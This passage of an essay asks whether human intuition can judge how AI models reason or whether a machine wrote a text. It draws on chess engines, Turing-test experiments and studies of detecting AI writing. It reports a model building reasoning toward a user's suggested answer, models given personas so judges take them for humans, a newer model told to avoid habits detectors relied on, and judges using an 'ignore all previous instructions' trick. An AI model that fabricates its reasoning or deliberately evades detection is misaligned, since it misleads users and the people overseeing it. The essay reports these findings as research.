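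They also explain that unskilled intuitions can arise because people often answer an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing. When asked to guess the university grades of a student who could read fluently at four, most people choose grades as impressive as the early reading, although the two are not closely related. A grandmaster who wonders what produced a machine's move may likewise be working out what a person would have to think to play it.

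A researcher chatting with a language model can often check whether its answers are right, and with practice she may become good at predicting which questions it will get wrong. But she gets no feedback on how it reaches its answers, and some of what she sees may mislead her, as the typhoid doctor's patients misled him. If she suggests an answer and asks the model to show its working, it may construct reasoning that leads to her suggestion, as Claude did with the cosine problem, and she could easily take this as confirmation. Developers also keep replacing the models she has learned about.

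An interpretability researcher who predicts the results of experiments is better placed, because he can check his predictions. For example, he might predict that suppressing the features for "rabbit" will make a model end its line with "habit", then see whether the new line does. After several hundred predictions he might develop skill, as long as networks are similar enough for lessons about one to apply to the next. That isn't certain, since Gemma and Qwen turned out to handle rhymes differently.

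Anthropic's researchers expected Claude to improvise its rhymes and were wrong, but one wrong prediction is little evidence of how often such researchers are right. They could find out by recording their predictions before each experiment and counting how many were right. They get no comparable feedback when they name a feature without testing the name, because sensible names fit features in untrained networks almost as well as features in trained ones.

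### Cues learned from people

A few of the cues the neonatal nurses used were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Even an experienced doctor would have misread them if he had treated only adults. People who judge machines by cues learned from other people run the same risk.

A refined quiet move is a good sign of positional judgement in a human chess player. People calculate too slowly to examine millions of positions, so anyone who regularly finds such moves must be recognising something about the position. Deep Blue could examine millions, so the same move was much weaker evidence of how it had been thinking, if it was thinking at all.

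Fluent writing is a similar cue, because people usually have to learn about a subject before they can write clearly about it. *AI and its consequences for the written word* quotes the Swedish poet Esaias Tegnér, "what is dimly said is dimly thought", and suggests that admirers of chatbots have turned this into "what is clearly said is clearly thought". The second claim doesn't follow from the first, though it may still be true. A language model has learned from far more text than anyone could read, so it may be able to write a clear paragraph about freezing whether or not it represents the facts about ice. Few people could write one without knowing those facts. A clear paragraph is therefore strong evidence that a person understands the subject, but we don't know how much evidence it provides that a machine does.

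Poor work can mislead in the same way. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which teachers tried to tell essays by learners of English from essays by a chatbot. New teachers generally couldn't. Experienced teachers did slightly better with good essays but failed with weak ones. The suggested explanation is that they didn't realise a chatbot could write below its ability. A weak essay is normally a sign of a weak writer, but a chatbot can produce one on request.

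### Judges who chose the machine

When people judge whether a person or a machine wrote something, they are also judging what lies behind an output. Researchers know the right answer, so they can measure how often people are correct.

ELIZA, the chatbot the Eliza effect is named after, is the historical warning against relying on intuition here. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that some people treated the chatbot as a candidate for the Turing test, although its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, objected.

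*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports an experiment that included ELIZA alongside modern models. In each game, a judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a program on a split screen for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. The judges, 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people recruited online, played 1,023 games. Some models received only basic instructions to pass as human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. The team later repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute games.

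| Program | Chosen as the human, 5 minutes | Chosen as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | Not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, basic instructions | 36% | Not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, basic instructions | 21% | Not tested |

If the judges had been guessing, they would have judged each program to be the human half the time. They judged GPT-4.5 with the persona to be the human in 73 per cent of its games, and the real person in only 27 per cent. A verdict of "human" was therefore about 0.4 times as likely for a person as for the program, which made it evidence that the witness was a machine.

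The judges' cues explain much of this. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. The reasons they gave most often were about style, such as a typo or a human-sounding phrase. Jones and Bergen conclude that a witness wins by matching the judge's idea of how people behave, which a real person may not do. Such ideas helped even ELIZA, which some judges took for human because it seemed sarcastic. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude".

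Judges did best when they typed something strange or tried a trick such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. But few judges did this, and those who did may have been more skilled in other ways.

The judges received no feedback between games. Neither knowing more about language models nor using chatbots more often made a consistent difference to their accuracy. They were not specialists, though, and Jones and Bergen suggest that experts in AI or psychology might do better.

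How well people can tell humans from machines varies with the setting. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports on 36 games in Finland, where researchers expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. The judges' final answers were right 47 per cent of the time, wrong 44 per cent and undecided in the rest. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people classified spoken dialogues correctly about 73 per cent of the time, probably because speech gave them cues that text lacks. The best of nine AI models was correct 63 per cent of the time.

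### Readers who recognised machine-written articles

Some people can recognise a machine's writing extremely well. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired readers to judge whether a person or a language model had written each of 300 English non-fiction articles. Half came from publications such as National Geographic and The New York Times, and language models had written the other half to match the titles, subtitles and lengths of the first. The majority vote of five readers who often used chatbots for writing was wrong about only one article.

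In the first round of 60 articles, these readers caught 93 per cent of the machine-written ones and wrongly flagged 3 or 4 per cent of the human ones. Four readers who didn't use chatbots for writing caught 57 per cent and wrongly flagged about 52 per cent. A verdict of "machine" thus had a likelihood ratio of over 20 from the first group and about 1.1 from the second. Yet the second group's average self-rated confidence was 4.0 out of 5, not far below the first group's 4.4.

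The less successful readers suspected any unusual word and any neutral tone. The successful readers knew which words chatbots overused, such as "testament" and "crucial", and noticed the habit of listing things in threes. One spotted invented names such as Emily and Sarah, at least one of which appeared in 63 per cent of GPT-4o's articles and 70 per cent of Claude's. Another concentrated on whether the quotations sounded natural. Because the successful readers relied on different cues, they tended to make different mistakes, and the majority vote corrected most of these.

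Russell and colleagues chose the five for their accuracy, so the result doesn't show that frequent users in general are this good. One came from an initial group of five readers. The team then tested another ten frequent users on five difficult articles. Five of these users passed, and four of them did well enough on the full set of 60 articles to join the study.

Both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions help explain the readers' success. First, machine-written text contains reliable cues, which software can find too. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97 per cent of fully machine-written texts and misclassified one of 9,687 human ones as machine-written. Second, although the researchers gave the readers no feedback, the readers had probably received plenty in their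 ordinary work, since someone who asks a chatbot for a draft and then edits it knows that the chatbot wrote the draft.

It is much harder for the editor to tell how the chatbot produced the draft. The mechanism may not leave a distinctive trace in the text the way a writer's habits do. The editor also never finds out whether the model planned a sentence or improvised it, so years of editing give her no practice at telling the difference.

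Even identifying the source of every text correctly would not require knowing how the models work. In Desai and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98 per cent of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It needed only to recognise their styles. Different models can also have similar styles. Models usually mistook the Chinese model Kimi K3 for Claude. Desai and colleagues suggest that some models may have learned from other companies' models, which could give them a similar style without the same internal workings.

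### Computer help in chess

Strong chess players face a similar problem when they suspect an opponent of using a chess engine. Researchers could test their judgement by showing them games played with and without computer help and counting how often they correctly tell which is which. But the earlier detection work described in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) relies mainly on statistics and trained classifiers, not on players' impressions.

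*Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) describes strong players' gut feelings as the only direct evidence of cheating on online servers, apart from rare confessions. It claims that experienced players can recognise a superhuman opponent. This is plausible, partly because a program that is ahead often plays safe moves that a person would consider slack. But players rarely learn whether a suspicion was correct, so they have little chance to improve their judgement. People have also adopted many of the programs' techniques, which makes human and program play harder to tell apart.

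The simplest statistical method for detecting cheating in chess counts how often a player chooses the engine's top-ranked move. This can be misleading, since everyone chooses that move when it is the only sensible one. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan and his collaborators developed models that allow for the difficulty of each position and the strength of the player. A player is suspicious if they make fewer or smaller mistakes than someone of their strength should.

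These methods need a lot of evidence. *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026) simulated cheats who consulted an engine only on the hardest of their 40 moves in each game. Over a match of 40 games, the test had almost no chance of catching someone who took help on five or fewer moves a game. The chance was 15 per cent with eight assisted moves, 79 per cent with twelve and about 100 per cent with twenty.

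A grandmaster might notice something that this test misses, such as a plan that no person would follow. But the simulation is a reason to be cautious about any suspicion based on one or two moves, as Kasparov's was in 1997. Mixed authorship is harder to detect in writing too. In a sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly labelled the prose in all the fully human texts and 96.5 per cent of the fully machine-written ones. It was right 81 per cent of the time when a person had supplied the ideas and a model had written or polished the prose.

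### Whether experience helps

A defender of expert impressions can reply that people's intuition will improve as they get used to these machines. Milička and colleagues tested this in early 2025 with 254 native speakers of Czech. Each participant saw 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words each, one from a human text and the other GPT-4o's continuation of the same text. Participants said which was human and how confident they were. One group learned after each pair whether they had been right, and the other learned their results only at the end.

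The group with immediate feedback was right 65 per cent of the time, against 55 per cent for the other group. With feedback, the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5 per cent with each trial. Participants without feedback didn't improve, and a few were wrong most of the time, presumably because they stuck to a mistaken rule. The group without feedback was also least accurate when most confident, doing worse than chance at the top of the confidence scale, a problem that feedback largely removed.

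So intuition about a machine can improve within an hour or so, but familiarity alone didn't produce the improvement. How often the participants used AI made no measurable difference in either group, as Jones and Bergen also found. The frequent users in Russell and colleagues' study did succeed, but they worked with machine-written text, had passed a test of accuracy and were judging whole articles instead of 100-word passages. One unsuccessful reader in that study also used chatbots every day, but worked in finance and operations and didn't use them for writing.

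In chess, too, people improved after they found out the right answer. The champions predicted AlphaZero's moves better after they had studied its solutions, and Deep Blue's builders learned to trust its strange moves by investigating them. The Czech participants' training taught them to recognise who wrote a passage, but it could not have taught them how GPT-4o composed it. Experience could also improve intuition about mechanisms, but only if people regularly compared their guesses with the results of inspection.

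Even well-founded experience can go out of date when the machine changes. One of Russell and colleagues' five experts caught between 87 and 100 per cent of the machine-written articles in each of the first three rounds. The next articles came from OpenAI's newer o1-pro, which used contractions and colloquial language. The expert took these as signs of a human writer and caught only 17 per cent. In the last round, o1-pro had instructions to avoid the habits the experts had described, and the same expert caught none.
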